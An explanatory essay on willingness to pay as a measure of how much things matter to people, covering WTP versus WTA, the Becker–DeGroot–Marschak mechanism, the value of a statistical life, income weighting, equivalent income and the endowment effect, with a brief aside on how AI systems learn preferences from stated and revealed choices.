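# Willingness to pay as a measure of how much something matters, and the inference of human values from stated and revealed preferences

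## Willingness to pay, and three senses in which something can matter

Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most money a person would give up to get something. Economists use it to put very different goods on one scale, including goods that no shop sells, such as cleaner air or a lower risk of cancer. They often treat it as a measure of how much the person values the good. That reading seems natural for many everyday purchases, but less so when people differ greatly in wealth. For example, a mother might offer her last $30 for medicine that her sick child needs, while a wealthy collector pays $60,000 for an enamel snuffbox and rarely looks at it again. The collector pays 2,000 times as much as the mother offers, yet hardly anyone would infer that the snuffbox matters more to the collector than the child's recovery matters to the mother.

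Part of the explanation is that the collector has more money. A person's marginal utility of money, which is how much one more dollar is worth to them, usually falls as they get richer. But "matters" also has several senses, and a payment can measure one without measuring the others.

### Paying and accepting

Economists generally credit the term to Jules Dupuit, a French engineer. According to Donaldson (2011), he used the concept when trying to work out whether Paris should build another bridge over the Seine. Such a measure is useful in a case like this because the city has to decide whether to build the bridge before anyone has paid to cross it.

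Willingness to pay (WTP) differs from price. If a cup of coffee costs $3, everyone who buys one pays $3, including a customer who would have paid up to $8. The $5 difference is that customer's consumer surplus. A price therefore gives only a lower limit on the WTP of those who buy and an upper limit on the WTP of those who decline.

Willingness to accept (WTA) is the smallest sum a person would take to give something up or go without it. Both quantities have exact definitions in terms of utility, a number that is higher for situations the person prefers. Write u(w, 1) for the utility of having wealth w together with the good, and u(w, 0) for the utility of the same wealth without it. Then:

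u(w − WTP, 1) = u(w, 0)

u(w + WTA, 0) = u(w, 1)

The first equation describes a buyer who pays the most they are willing to pay, so the purchase leaves them exactly as satisfied as before. The second describes a seller who receives just enough to make up for the loss. The two amounts are equal under quasi-linear utility, the assumption that a dollar is worth the same to a person however much money they have. Utility is then w plus a fixed amount v for having the good, and both equations give v.

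Property rights can determine which of the two sums an analyst should ask about. If a factory pollutes a lake and the people on the shore have no right to clean water, the relevant sum is what they would pay for treatment. If they do have that right, it is the compensation they would accept for putting up with the pollution.

### Strength of preference, welfare and felt importance

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to some person or group and ranks one thing relative to another. Strength of preference is how much more a person wants one thing than another. For example, two passengers may both prefer a window seat to an aisle seat, though one would take a later flight to get it and the other would not bother to ask.

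Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses a gift to a development charity to distinguish welfare from moral value. The gift may be morally good and may benefit the people it helps, but whether giving it was good for the giver remains an open question.

Felt importance is how important a person feels or says something is, whether or not it affects their own life. People attach this kind of importance to the survival of a language they do not speak, or to justice in a country they will never visit.

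These three senses often go together. A parent wants a child to recover more than almost anything else, regards the recovery as supremely important, and will have a better life if it happens. But for any two of the senses, something can matter in one and not the other. For example, a smoker eight hours into a long flight who would pay $50 for a cigarette and can think of little else has a very strong preference for it, but would not include that cigarette in a list of what is important in life.

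Preference and welfare separate in two of the cases with which Sunstein (2007), in *Willingness To Pay vs. Welfare*, opens. Wilson, a very wealthy New Yorker, would pay $1,000,000 for a summer home in Aspen. If she bought it she would miss her friends, get little enjoyment from the house and eventually stop using it, so she would be better off keeping the money. Andrews, who is poor, will not pay $600 for health insurance that would greatly improve her health and her chronic back problem, and the gain to her life would far exceed the loss of the $600. Wilson wants something that would do her little good, and Andrews turns down something that would do her a great deal. Sunstein's interest in such cases comes from a view about why anyone should consult WTP at all. On that view a payment has no importance in itself, and policymakers should attend to it because people who would pay a lot for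 something will probably gain a lot from having it. (Sunstein mentions a second possible ground, respect for people's autonomy, and sets it mostly aside.)

Something can feel important to a person without affecting their welfare. Heathwood's *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"* discusses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has what people believe to be a fatal disease. He sympathizes and strongly wants the stranger to be cured. The stranger later recovers, but Parfit never hears of it. His desire has been fulfilled, yet it is hard to believe that the cure made his own life go better. A theory on which welfare consists in the fulfilment of all of a person's desires implies that it did, and Parfit took this as a reason to reject the theory. If someone had asked him to contribute to the stranger's treatment, he might have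 given a good deal, and the amount would have reflected his concern for the stranger rather than any improvement in his own life.

### Words and choices, rankings and amounts

Evidence about what people want comes in two main forms: stated preferences, which an observer reads from what a person says, including answers to hypothetical questions, and revealed preferences, which an observer infers from what a person chooses. In the simplest method of inference, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, choosing X when Y was also available shows that the chooser ranks X at least as high as Y. For example, a shopper who takes pears from a stall that also has apples shows that they rank pears at least as high as apples. Answers to questions are harder to classify than the two labels suggest, because an economist can treat an answer either as behaviour, like buying pears, or as a report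 by someone with privileged access to their own mind. The AI Safety Book, an online textbook, adds idealised preferences, the ones a person would hold with perfect information and judgement, though nobody can observe these directly.

Separately, evidence about preferences can be ordinal or cardinal. Ordinal data give only a ranking. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, any numbers in the right order represent that ranking, whether 3, 2 and 1 or 300, 2 and 1. Cardinal data also give the size of the differences. In degrees Celsius, for example, the step from 27 to 29 is as large as the step from 41 to 43. Strength of preference is cardinal information. A single choice between tea and coffee does not supply it, since someone who mildly prefers tea and someone who strongly prefers it will both pick tea.

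Much of the appeal of money as a measure is that analysts can do arithmetic with it. If someone would pay $9 for the tea and $3 for the coffee, an analyst can subtract one amount from the other, add up such amounts over a population and compare them with the cost of supplying the drinks.

### How researchers obtain a figure

Purchases are the most direct source of evidence about WTP, but one purchase reveals little. Berry, Fischer and Guiteras (2012), in *Eliciting and Utilizing Willingness to Pay*, point out that when someone agrees to buy a product for $2, a researcher cannot tell whether that person's WTP was $2.01 or $20. Researchers can learn more by randomly offering different people different prices, as the three economists did with a household water filter in villages in northern Ghana. Of the respondents offered the filter for 2 cedis, 92 percent accepted, compared with 47 percent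 at 4 cedis and 20 percent at 6 cedis. Because the prices were random, roughly 45 percent of such people must have a WTP between 2 and 4 cedis, though the method does not show which people they are.

When something isn't sold in a market, researchers can ask people in a survey what they would pay for it, a method called contingent valuation. Sunstein ran a small survey of this kind with about thirty-five students at Harvard Law School. He asked them to suppose that arsenic in drinking water gave them an annual cancer risk of one in 500,000, and that the government proposed to cut this to one in 600,000. They chose how much they would pay each year in higher water bills for the proposal, with options from $25 to over $400. He then reversed the change and asked for their willingness to accept (WTA), measured by how much their water bills would have to fall before they favoured looser regulation.

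Choice experiments estimate WTP without asking respondents to name an amount. Respondents see two or more versions of a product, each with its own features and price, and pick one, then repeat this with other sets. A statistical model then finds the weights on the features and price that best account for the choices. Suppose extra memory adds 0.6 to the estimated utility of a phone and each additional dollar of price subtracts 0.02. The memory then offsets a price increase of 0.6 / 0.02 = 30 dollars, which is the estimated WTP for it. The choices are usually hypothetical, so they still count as stated preferences.

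### The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism

The mechanism that Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published in 1964 yields an exact sum for each person, with real money at stake. The buyer names a bid, and then someone draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than the bid, the buyer gets the good and pays the drawn price. Otherwise there is no sale.

Suppose Rosa would pay at most $10 for a lamp, so her gain from buying it is $10 minus the price she pays. The price is equally likely to be $4, $8, $12 or $16. The table shows her result for an honest bid of $10, an underbid of $6 and an overbid of $14.

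| Price drawn | Bid of $6 | Bid of $10 | Bid of $14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | buys, gains $6 | buys, gains $6 | buys, gains $6 |
| $8 | no sale | buys, gains $2 | buys, gains $2 |
| $12 | no sale | no sale | buys, loses $2 |
| $16 | no sale | no sale | no sale |
| Average result | gains $1.50 | gains $2.00 | gains $1.50 |

Underbidding changes the outcome only when the price falls between $6 and $10, in which case Rosa misses a purchase she would have been glad to make. If she overbids, the outcome changes only when the price falls between $10 and $14, and she has to pay more than the lamp is worth to her. Neither can get her a lower price, because her bid determines only whether she buys, so she has no reason to feign indifference as she would in an ordinary negotiation.

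The same result holds for any distribution of prices. Let v be the buyer's true maximum, b the bid and f(p) the probability density of price p. The expected gain is the integral of (v − p)f(p) from 0 to b, and its derivative with respect to b is (v − b)f(b). Raising the bid therefore never reduces the expected gain while b is below v, and never increases it once b is above v, so no bid does better than b = v. The argument assumes that the buyer cares only about the good and the money, and judges gambles by their expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

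Berry and his co-authors trace the first known attempt at such a sale to 1797, when Goethe wanted to learn what his poem *Hermann and Dorothea* was worth to the publisher Friedrich Vieweg. Goethe put a price in a sealed envelope and invited Vieweg to bid against it. Goethe's lawyer told Vieweg the price, so Goethe never found out the most Vieweg would have paid.

*Eliciting and Utilizing Willingness-to-Pay* (Berry, Fischer and Guiteras, 2020) reports a study in Ghana that also used the mechanism, with about half of its 1,265 respondents, most of them mothers. Families had two weeks to see a water filter in use, taste the water and raise money. Each woman then practised by bidding on a bar of soap. After she named a bid, the surveyor asked whether she would still want to buy at a slightly higher price, and she could raise her bid until she said no. The filter sale followed the same steps,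 and she drew the price herself from wooden beads in an opaque cup. The median bid was 2.5 cedis, for a filter that cost about 21 cedis (15 US dollars) to make and deliver.

The bid is the most a household would pay for a filter. To infer from it how much the household values a child's health, Berry and colleagues must assume that the household knows what the filter does for children's health and wants it only for that reason, not for the taste of the water. They must also assume that the household counts only diarrhoea in children aged five and under, has access to enough cash, and finds the filter no more trouble than its present arrangements.

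### Two ways in which AI systems learn what people want

Developers of AI systems draw on the same two kinds of evidence. Inverse reinforcement learning uses revealed preferences, inferring the goals that would explain an agent's observed behaviour. If a driver regularly takes a longer road along a river, an algorithm might infer that the driver likes the view or dislikes traffic lights, depending on which better fits the driver's other trips. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model towards outputs that people prefer when they compare or rate them. Typically, a rater reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. The AI Safety Book classes such judgements as stated preferences, since the rater evaluates the answers without having to act on either. These comparisons are also ordinal, meaning that they record which answer is better but not by how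 much.

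## Why equal concern can produce unequal payments

The mother who offers $30 for medicine and the collector who pays $60,000 for a snuffbox differ in what they want and also in what a dollar is worth to them. A simple model separates the two. Let v(w) be the utility a person gets from having wealth w, and suppose that some good would add Δu to it. The most the person would pay, m, is the sum whose loss exactly cancels that gain:

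v(w) − v(w − m) = Δu

When m is small compared with w, the left side is close to m multiplied by v′(w), which is the marginal utility of money. Dividing by v′(w) gives

m ≈ Δu / v′(w)

Willingness to pay is roughly the gain in utility divided by the marginal utility of money. A payment can be large because the good benefits the person a lot or because the person barely misses the money, and the amount alone is not enough to tell which.

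A common choice for v is the natural logarithm, which Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738. One more dollar then adds about 1/w to utility, so someone with ten times the wealth gets a tenth as much from it. Suppose Ines has $20,000, Martin has $200,000, and a course of physiotherapy would raise the utility of each by 0.05. The approximation gives a WTP of $1,000 for Ines and $10,000 for Martin. The exact solution is m = w(1 − e^(−Δu)), so each would pay about 4.88% of their wealth. That is about $975 for Ines and $9,750 for Martin, who would pay ten times as much for the same gain in utility.

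The calculation also runs backwards. If each of them would pay at most $1,000 for something, the gain is −ln(1 − m/w).

| | Ines ($20,000) | Martin ($200,000) |
|---|---|---|
| WTP for a gain of 0.05 | about $975 | about $9,750 |
| Gain implied by a WTP of $1,000 | 0.0513 | 0.0050 |

The same $1,000 implies a gain about ten times as large for Ines. An economist who adds up payments would count the two gains as equal, and so would a developer who trained an AI model on the payments.

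All of this assumes that Ines and Martin get utility from money in the same way and that their utilities share a scale. Their purchases could not establish this. Someone who rejects comparisons of utility between people can still accept the first equation for each person separately, but cannot say that the two gains are equal.

### When the problem can be ignored

Quasi-linear utility removes the difficulty by holding the denominator, v′(w), constant, so a dollar is worth the same to a person whatever their wealth. If an analyst also gives everyone's dollar the same value, v′(w) is 1 for both Ines and Martin, and WTP equals the gain in utility.

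This simplification is harmless when one person is choosing among cheap things at one moment. If Ines would pay $9 for a pot of tea and $3 for a coffee, then with logarithmic utility the tea is worth 3.0005 times as much to her as the coffee, so the ratio of the payments is almost exactly right. The ratio is less accurate for larger sums. If she would pay $9,000 for one operation and $3,000 for another, the first is worth about 3.7 times as much to her, because the last few thousand dollars would be much harder to give up than the first few. Her WTP can also change over time when the benefit doesn't. If she lost half her wealth, her WTP for the physiotherapy would fall from $975 to $488, though it would do her as much good as before. When we compare Ines with Martin, the assumption leaves out the very difference that made their payments unequal.

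### Water, diamonds and substitutes

Even among people with the same wealth, price can be a poor guide to how much something matters. Adam Smith observed in 1776 that water is extremely useful but can be exchanged for almost nothing, while a diamond has hardly any use but can be exchanged for many other goods. Later economists resolved the puzzle by distinguishing the value of one more unit from the value of the whole supply.

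Suppose a household would pay $50 a day for its first 20 litres of water, for drinking and cooking, $4 for the next 100, for washing, and 10 cents for another 100 to water the lawn. At a tenth of a cent per litre, it buys all 220 litres for 22 cents, though it would have paid $54.10 rather than go without water. The price matches the value of a litre used on the lawn. Diamonds are so scarce that even the last one sold goes to someone who would pay a great deal for it.

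Substitutes can also lead people who care equally about something to pay different amounts. If two antibiotics work equally well and one costs $5, a patient has no reason to pay more than $5 for the other, even if the infection would be fatal without treatment. WTP for a good measures the difference between having it and having the next best thing. The $5 limit is therefore good evidence of what the second antibiotic is worth to the patient when the first is available, but we can infer almost nothing from it about how much the patient wants to live.

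### The value of a statistical life

Regulators value the lives a rule would save using the value of a statistical life (VSL), which comes from what people would pay to avoid a small risk of death. In an example from Sunstein, the median person would pay $60 to remove a risk of one in 100,000. A group of 100,000 such people would together pay $6 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the VSL is $6 million. A law that prevented 100 deaths at a cost of $800 million would fail a cost-benefit test, because its benefits would come to only $600 million.

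The $6 million is a price for many small reductions in risk. It does not mean that anyone in the group would agree to die for that amount or pay it to escape certain death. Most of them do not have $6 million, and someone facing certain death might offer everything they own.

Because the calculation divides a payment by a tiny probability, a small error in that probability has a large effect on the result. In his classroom survey about arsenic, Sunstein treated the reduction in risk as one in 100,000, so he took the median answer of $50 to imply a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $5 million. But the risk in the survey fell from one in 500,000 to one in 600,000, a reduction of only one in 3 million, so the median answer implies a VSL of $150 million.

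Estimates of VSL also vary greatly between countries. Sunstein lists $1.2 million to $1.5 million for India and $19.9 million for the United Kingdom, in 2000 US dollars. Income explains only part of this variation. Taiwan was much richer than India, but its figure is below $1 million, and a later study of road safety in Delhi found only $150,000.

To show what would follow from treating such differences as differences in welfare, Sunstein imagines two programmes, one in India and one in France. Each costs $600 and removes a one-in-10,000 risk of death for fifty people. The people in India would pay $20 each, or $1,000 in total, and those in France $350 each, or $17,500. Measured by WTP, the French programme is worth 17.5 times as much, although the expected number of deaths prevented is the same. Sunstein sees no reason to think that the French programme does more for welfare.

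### Sunstein and his critics on who pays

Sunstein still defends governments' use of WTP in what he calls core cases, where well-informed people would bear the cost of what they get. He illustrates this with Paretoville, an imaginary city in which everyone has the same income and wealth. If its citizens would pay at most a certain sum to reduce a risk, a government that makes them pay more for that reduction does not help them.

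Sunstein thinks that making people pay more for something than they are willing to pay leaves them worse off, even if they are poor. Smith, who is poor and has no television, would greatly enjoy one but would pay at most $75 for it. Jones, who is rich and already has a good set, would pay $1,000 for another that would add little to his life. Smith's lower figure doesn't show that he would enjoy a television less, but making him buy one for $100 would still leave him worse off. For the same reason, Sunstein thinks India's government should not use the American value of a statistical life when its own citizens will pay for the protection. Beneficiaries often do pay. After American states introduced workers' compensation, nonunionized workers' wages fell by almost exactly the expected value of the benefits, and water companies pass the cost of cleaner water on to their customers.

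The argument changes when somebody else pays. Suppose removing a risk from drinking water costs $50 per person. The people who drink the water would each pay $20 to remove the risk, but they bear only $5 of the cost, while company owners and employees bear the other $45. The regulation fails a cost-benefit test, but it could still raise total welfare if the people who lose the $45 would hardly notice it. Sunstein thinks air pollution rules in California may have worked this way. Buyers of new cars paid $1,000 to $2,000 for equipment that reduced emissions, and the poorest neighbourhoods saw the greatest improvement in air quality. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that a cost-benefit analysis based on WTP should not settle the matter when the beneficiaries are poor and those who pay are wealthy.

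In *Wasting Away in Paretoville*, a reply to Sunstein, Heinzerling and Ackerman (2007) agree that WTP is a poor measure of welfare. But they consider Paretoville a peripheral case rather than the core one, because real people lack information, affect one another by what they buy, and have to share many goods. For example, if John wants a war and Cindy does not, no purchase can satisfy them both. They also ask why Sunstein considers how much people who breathe dirty air would pay for cleaner air, rather than how much polluters would pay to keep polluting.

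The point about shared goods seriously weakens the argument from Paretoville. Sunstein's reason for respecting WTP was that nobody should have to pay more for a thing than it is worth to them, but some people almost always will when the thing is a war or a national air-quality standard. The other objections mainly show that the core case is rare. They do not refute the claim that making an informed poor person pay more than their WTP harms that person.

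Heinzerling and Ackerman also raise the possibility of expressing WTP as a percentage of income, though they know of nobody who has proposed it. With logarithmic utility, expressing WTP as a percentage of wealth removes the difference between Ines and Martin, who would each give up 4.9 percent of their wealth for the same gain. But the calculation depends on comparing one person's utility with another's, which many economists have refused to do since the 1930s. Sunstein accepts such comparisons in a footnote, and his critics think this should lead him to give up much more of conventional welfare economics than he does.

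### Bar-Gill's measure of the distortion

Bar-Gill (2021), in *Willingness to Pay*, provides a way to measure how misleading WTP is in a given case, which Sunstein lacked. He compares a policy that helps only a rich person with one that helps only a poor person, and finds how small the rich person's gain must be for both to pay the same amount. If WTP tracked utility perfectly, they would pay the same only when their gains were equal. The smaller the rich person's gain is relative to the poor person's when they would pay the same, the less information WTP carries about utility. In the earlier example, Martin would pay $975 for a gain of 0.0049, a little under a tenth of the gain for which Ines would pay that amount. A government that relied on WTP would therefore choose a policy for Martin over one for Ines even if it did only a tenth as much good.

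Bar-Gill applies the method to American wealth data, using a logarithmic utility function calibrated to surveys of happiness. A person at the 60th percentile has about $170,000 and one at the 40th has about $50,000. When the effects are small, WTP can favour a policy that helps the richer person even if a policy that helps the poorer person would produce about 3.4 times as much utility, which is the ratio of their wealth. For the largest effect he considers, the multiple is nearly 17. Between the 70th percentile ($280,000) and the 30th ($19,000), the multiple ranges from about 14 for small effects to about 200 for the largest. The distortion grows with the size of the benefit because poor people reach the limit of what they can pay. Once someone has offered everything above subsistence, their WTP cannot rise even if the policy would help them more.

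These figures assume that everyone has the same logarithmic curve, and Bar-Gill does not defend any particular function. His argument depends more on two distinctions that also hold for other curves. The first is whether the people affected by a policy pay for it, and the second is whether the analyst uses each affected person's own WTP or a single average for the whole population.

| | Each person's own WTP | One average WTP for everyone |
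|---|---|---|
| Others pay, as with schools funded from general taxes | favours policies that help the rich | works well for benefits that everyone values alike, such as lower risk of death |
| Those affected pay, as with safety features in cars | weighs the benefit against what the person would give up | makes the poor overpay and denies the rich things they would gladly buy |

American agencies use some values that vary with income and some that don't. The Department of Transportation values an hour saved for air passengers more than an hour saved for bus passengers, because people who fly have higher incomes. For risks of death, agencies normally use one value of a statistical life (VSL) for everyone. If a taxpayer-funded program could save either 1,000 rich people or 2,000 poor people, an agency using a single VSL would save the 2,000 poor people, while an agency using what each person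 is willing to pay might save the 1,000 rich people.

Using a single figure for everyone does harm when the poor must pay for their own protection. Bar-Gill's formula implies that, for a small reduction in risk, the average WTP of the people at the 40th and 60th percentiles is 2.2 times what the poorer one would pay. (His text describes this as paying 20 percent too much, but the formula gives 120 percent.) For the 30th and 70th percentiles, it is 7.85 times. A low WTP here indicates that the person has more urgent uses for the money, so it is a good guide to whether they should buy the protection, though not to whether the protection would do them less good than it would do someone else.

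### Leaving fairness to taxes and transfers

One defence of unadjusted WTP is that governments should choose the policies with the largest net benefits in dollars and use taxes to help the poor. Suppose a safeguard is worth $20 to a poor household and would cost a rich one $50. If the rich household gives the poor one $30 instead, the poor household gets $10 more than the safeguard was worth to it, and the rich one saves $20. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, whom Sunstein cites, argue that redistribution through legal rules has no advantage over the income tax and is usually less efficient.

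Sunstein accepts that this would be best, but objects that the cash often never arrives. When legislators block redistributive taxes, the choice is between an inefficient safeguard and nothing, and he would choose the safeguard if it raises welfare. He thinks the case is stronger between countries, where there may be no way to make the transfer. Heinzerling and Ackerman add that if health is a better measure of welfare than accumulating consumer goods, cash may not make up for dirty air. They also doubt that high taxes harm incentives much, pointing out that the American economy grew by 3.7 percent a year from 1950 to 1963, when the top tax rate was 91 percent. That is weak evidence, since many other things also affected growth.

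The defence also requires some other way to judge taxes and transfers. A payment from a rich household to a poor one costs the rich household exactly what the poor one gains, so it cancels out in unweighted dollars, and any administrative expense makes it look like a loss. The economist Greg Leiserson and his colleague Kathleen Bryant argue that tax and transfer rules should be exempt from the cost-benefit analysis the White House requires (Speck 2026, *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*). Leiserson calls such requirements unsound in *Reforming regulation* (2026).

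If a government made every transfer it should, it would be justified in using willingness to pay to choose policies. But we still couldn't infer that people willing to pay more for a policy would gain more from it, unless taxes had also made a dollar worth the same to everyone.

### Weighting payments by income

Another response is to keep the payments but multiply each by a weight that is larger for people with lower incomes. In the United Kingdom, HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the official guide to appraising government proposals, gives a formula:

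weight = (national median income / group's median income)^1.3

Analysts first adjust incomes for household size and make-up. They then apply weights, so that £100 counts as about £246 for a group with half the national median income and about £41 for a group with twice the median. The Treasury allows weighting but does not require it for every proposal. Analysts who use weights must also show the unweighted results, so that ministers can see what difference the weights make.

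The exponent is an estimate of how quickly the marginal utility of money falls as income rises. An exponent of 1 corresponds to logarithmic utility. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* lists estimates of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5. It adopts 1.0 for comparing present with future benefits, but the formula for weighting rich and poor uses 1.3. If one person has ten times the income of another, a dollar to the poorer person counts for 10, 20 or 32 times as much as a dollar to the richer one under the three estimates.

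In November 2023 the US Office of Management and Budget revised Circular A-4, its guide to analysing regulations, for the first time since 2003. The final version recommended income weights, as the draft had, Xie notes in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The Food and Drug Administration published the first weighted analysis in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, in 2024, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025). The Trump administration rescinded the revision in 2025 and restored the 2003 guide, which does not recommend the weights. A similar 2023 revision of Circular A-94, which covers federal spending, was still in force when Robinson wrote *Guidance Is Not Enough* (2025).

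Using weights requires a contested judgement about distribution, which opponents say does not belong in a measure of efficiency. Leaving them out also requires a judgement, because it gives a dollar the same weight whoever receives it. A fixed weight works only for small benefits. In Bar-Gill's example of two people, an analyst must multiply the WTP of the poorer person, at the 30th percentile, by 7.85 for a small benefit and by 24.64 for a large one to get what someone with the pair's average wealth would pay. The multiplier is higher for the large benefit because the poorer person has reached the limit of what they can pay. Weights are unnecessary when the same income group receives the benefit and bears the cost, because they multiply both equally.

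### Equivalent income

A third approach, which the economist Marc Fleurbaey has done much to develop, uses WTP to measure how well off each person is before comparing people. It calculates each person's equivalent income, which is their income minus the most they would give up to have full health. With that income and perfect health, they would be just as satisfied as they are now.

Suppose Ann and Carl have the same chronic back pain and Ben is healthy:

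| | Income | WTP for full health | Equivalent income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | $30,000 | $9,000 | $21,000 |
| Ben | $24,000 | $0 | $24,000 |
| Carl | $200,000 | $60,000 | $140,000 |

Ann earns more than Ben but is worse off when measured by equivalent income. Carl would pay nearly seven times as much as Ann to end his pain, so an analyst who ranked treatments by WTP would start with him. But Carl has by far the highest equivalent income of the three, and a government that gives priority to the worst off would start with Ann. The government can use Ann's WTP to help assess how well off she is, without ranking it against Carl's.

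The approach still assumes that Ann's WTP is a good measure of what her health is worth to her. If she had lived with pain for so long that she would pay only $2,000 to end it, her equivalent income would be $28,000 and she would count as better off than Ben. That might be right if she truly cared more about other things. But Heinzerling and Ackerman warn that people with few opportunities can learn to want little, in which case her low WTP would understate her loss. Equivalent income also leaves open how much priority the worst off should have. If a treatment would help Ann a little and Ben a great deal, their equivalent incomes of $21,000 and $24,000 don't settle who should get it.

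## Different ways of asking for a value, and why the answers disagree

Ann's equivalent income depended on a single figure, the $9,000 she would give up for full health. If she has a settled value for her health, an interviewer should get about that figure by asking her to name it, offering her a series of prices, or having her choose between health and cash. More generally, if a person has a settled value for a thing, equivalent ways of asking should give about the same answer. Economists and psychologists have tested this by comparing what people would pay for a thing with what they would accept to part with it, and by comparing the prices people name with the choices they make and with the enjoyment they expect. The answers often disagree. Differences in wealth are not the cause, because the researchers either asked the same people both questions or assigned people to one question at random.

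### How far paying and accepting should differ

WTP and WTA are not quite equivalent, because a seller starts out owning the good and is to that extent richer. With logarithmic utility, the definitions of the two sums imply

WTA = WTP / (1 − WTP/w)

Ines has $20,000 and would pay $975 for a course of physiotherapy. If she already had the course, she would want about $1,025 to give it up. If she would pay $5 for a mug, she should be willing to sell one she already owned for about an eighth of a cent more.

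The two sums can differ far more when money is a poor substitute for the good. A person can pay only as much as their wealth allows, but they could demand any amount in compensation. Hanemann (1991), in *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, showed that the fewer substitutes a good has, the further apart its WTP and WTA can be. For example, suppose instead that Ines gets utility of 1 − 20,000/w from wealth w. Her present $20,000 gives her 0, and no amount of money would bring her to 1.

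| Utility the good adds | WTP | WTA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $198 | $202 |
| 0.5 | $6,667 | $20,000 |
| 0.9 | $9,474 | $180,000 |
| 1 | $10,000 | no sum is enough |

A winter coat might belong in the first row and a person's eyesight in the last, so a large gap does not prove that people are confused about what they want.

Experiments partly support this. In *Resolving Differences in Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, Shogren, Shin and Kliebenstein (1994) found that WTP and WTA converged for candy bars and coffee mugs, which have close substitutes. They did not converge for a reduction in a health risk, even after people had taken part in the market repeatedly. Horowitz and McConnell, in *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies*, found an average ratio of WTA to WTP of about 7, with the lowest ratios for goods that resemble money and the highest for public goods and others not sold in markets.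 Later averages over more studies are lower, at about 3.3 overall and 6.2 for environmental goods. Substitutes explain only part of the gap. *Experiments on the Difference between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (1993) reports that the gap shrank when people had a substitute available but remained significant.

### The endowment effect

In the standard experiment, some people receive a mug and state the lowest price they would accept for it, while others state the most they would pay for one. *What Can I Get For It?* (Lunn and Lunn, 2014) reports that the sellers' figure is generally at least twice the buyers'. Economists call this the endowment effect, since owning the mug seems to raise its value to the owner.

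In 1990, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler added a third group, the choosers, who did not own a mug and stated the smallest sum they would take instead of one. The choosers' figures were much closer to the buyers' than to the sellers'. But standard theory predicts that choosers and sellers will give the same figure, however easy or hard it is to replace a mug, because both will leave with either the mug or the money.

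The usual explanation is loss aversion, the tendency for a loss to weigh more than an equal gain. Suppose the mug is worth $5 and losses count double. A seller who feels the sale as a loss will ask $10. If the buyer also feels the payment as a loss, the buyer will offer only $2.50, and the ratio of asking price to offer is 4. If spending money already set aside for purchases does not feel like a loss, the buyer will offer the full $5 and the ratio is 2. The second version fits the choosers' valuations better.

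Lunn and Lunn think people apply habits from ordinary trade, where a seller who turns down one offer can wait for another, when they are asked to put a price on something. Suppose two mug owners both think it worth holding out for $8. One values her mug at $3, so she asks 2.7 times what it is worth to her, while the other values his at $6 and asks 1.3 times what it is worth to him. Loss aversion does not explain why the multiples differ in this way. In 23 sets of observations from seven published experiments, people who valued an item relatively little asked proportionally more for it, and people who valued it highly offered proportionally less. If this account is right, willingness to pay and willingness to accept both partly reflect people's guesses about what others would pay or accept.

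### Two sums that barely correlate

Loss aversion also implies that the people who dislike losses most should have the widest gaps between WTA and WTP. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, and found a more basic problem with both sums. They surveyed 4,000 US adults in representative samples through the polling company YouGov. The first survey, in early 2015, had 2,000 participants, of whom 1,465 answered a second one about six months later. Separate samples of 1,000 each took part in 2016 and 2020.

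Participants priced two lottery tickets, both as sellers and as buyers. A typical ticket gave a 50 percent chance of 10,000 points, worth about $10, and otherwise nothing. In the selling question, participants owned the ticket and chose, for each sum on a list, whether to keep the ticket or sell it. In the buying question, they had 10,000 points and chose, line by line, whether to keep them all or spend some on the ticket. The line at which they switched showed how much they valued the ticket. One question came near the start of the survey and the other near the end, in random order. Participants knew that one or two of their choices, drawn at random, would determine their pay.

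On average, people would sell a ticket for 90 percent of its expected value (the average amount it pays out) and buy it for 68 percent. About 58 percent asked more as sellers than they would pay as buyers, 12 percent named the same sum, and 30 percent asked less. The usual endowment effect therefore appeared, but people who would pay a lot for a ticket did not generally ask a lot for it. The correlation between the two sums was −0.11, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relation and 0 means none, so a person's WTP accounts for about 1 percent of the variation in WTA.

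Careless answers would also weaken a correlation, so the five economists looked for signs of them. They asked two similar questions for each measure, and the answers correlated at 0.64 to 0.83. Answers given six months apart correlated at 0.33 to 0.44, about as well as those of Caltech undergraduates. The figure of −0.11 is already corrected for measurement error, and leaving out people who failed attention checks did not change it. A clear positive correlation appeared only in unusual groups. It was 0.32 among people in the top 5 percent on a short intelligence test and 0.16 among students at the University of Pittsburgh. In five earlier experiments, with 790 participants in total, it was 0.13.

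The prediction that more loss-averse people would show a larger endowment effect failed too. Chapman and colleagues ran 150 comparisons across subgroups and methods, and found a significant positive relation between the two in only 6 and a significant negative relation in 20.

Yet WTA did correlate with answers to questions such as what certain payment people would find as good as a given gamble, which in effect ask them to sell the gamble. WTP correlated with answers to questions about how large a prize would tempt people to give up a certain payment, which in effect ask them to buy a gamble. People seem to have one fairly stable attitude to selling risks and another to buying them.

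Lottery tickets may be an unfavourable test. Everyone knows what a ticket pays, so people have less reason to value it differently than they would a piano. A pianist would probably both pay more for a piano and ask more for one than a neighbour who cannot play. The result shows how weak the link between buying and selling prices can be when tastes differ less obviously, but the figure may not be the same for every good.

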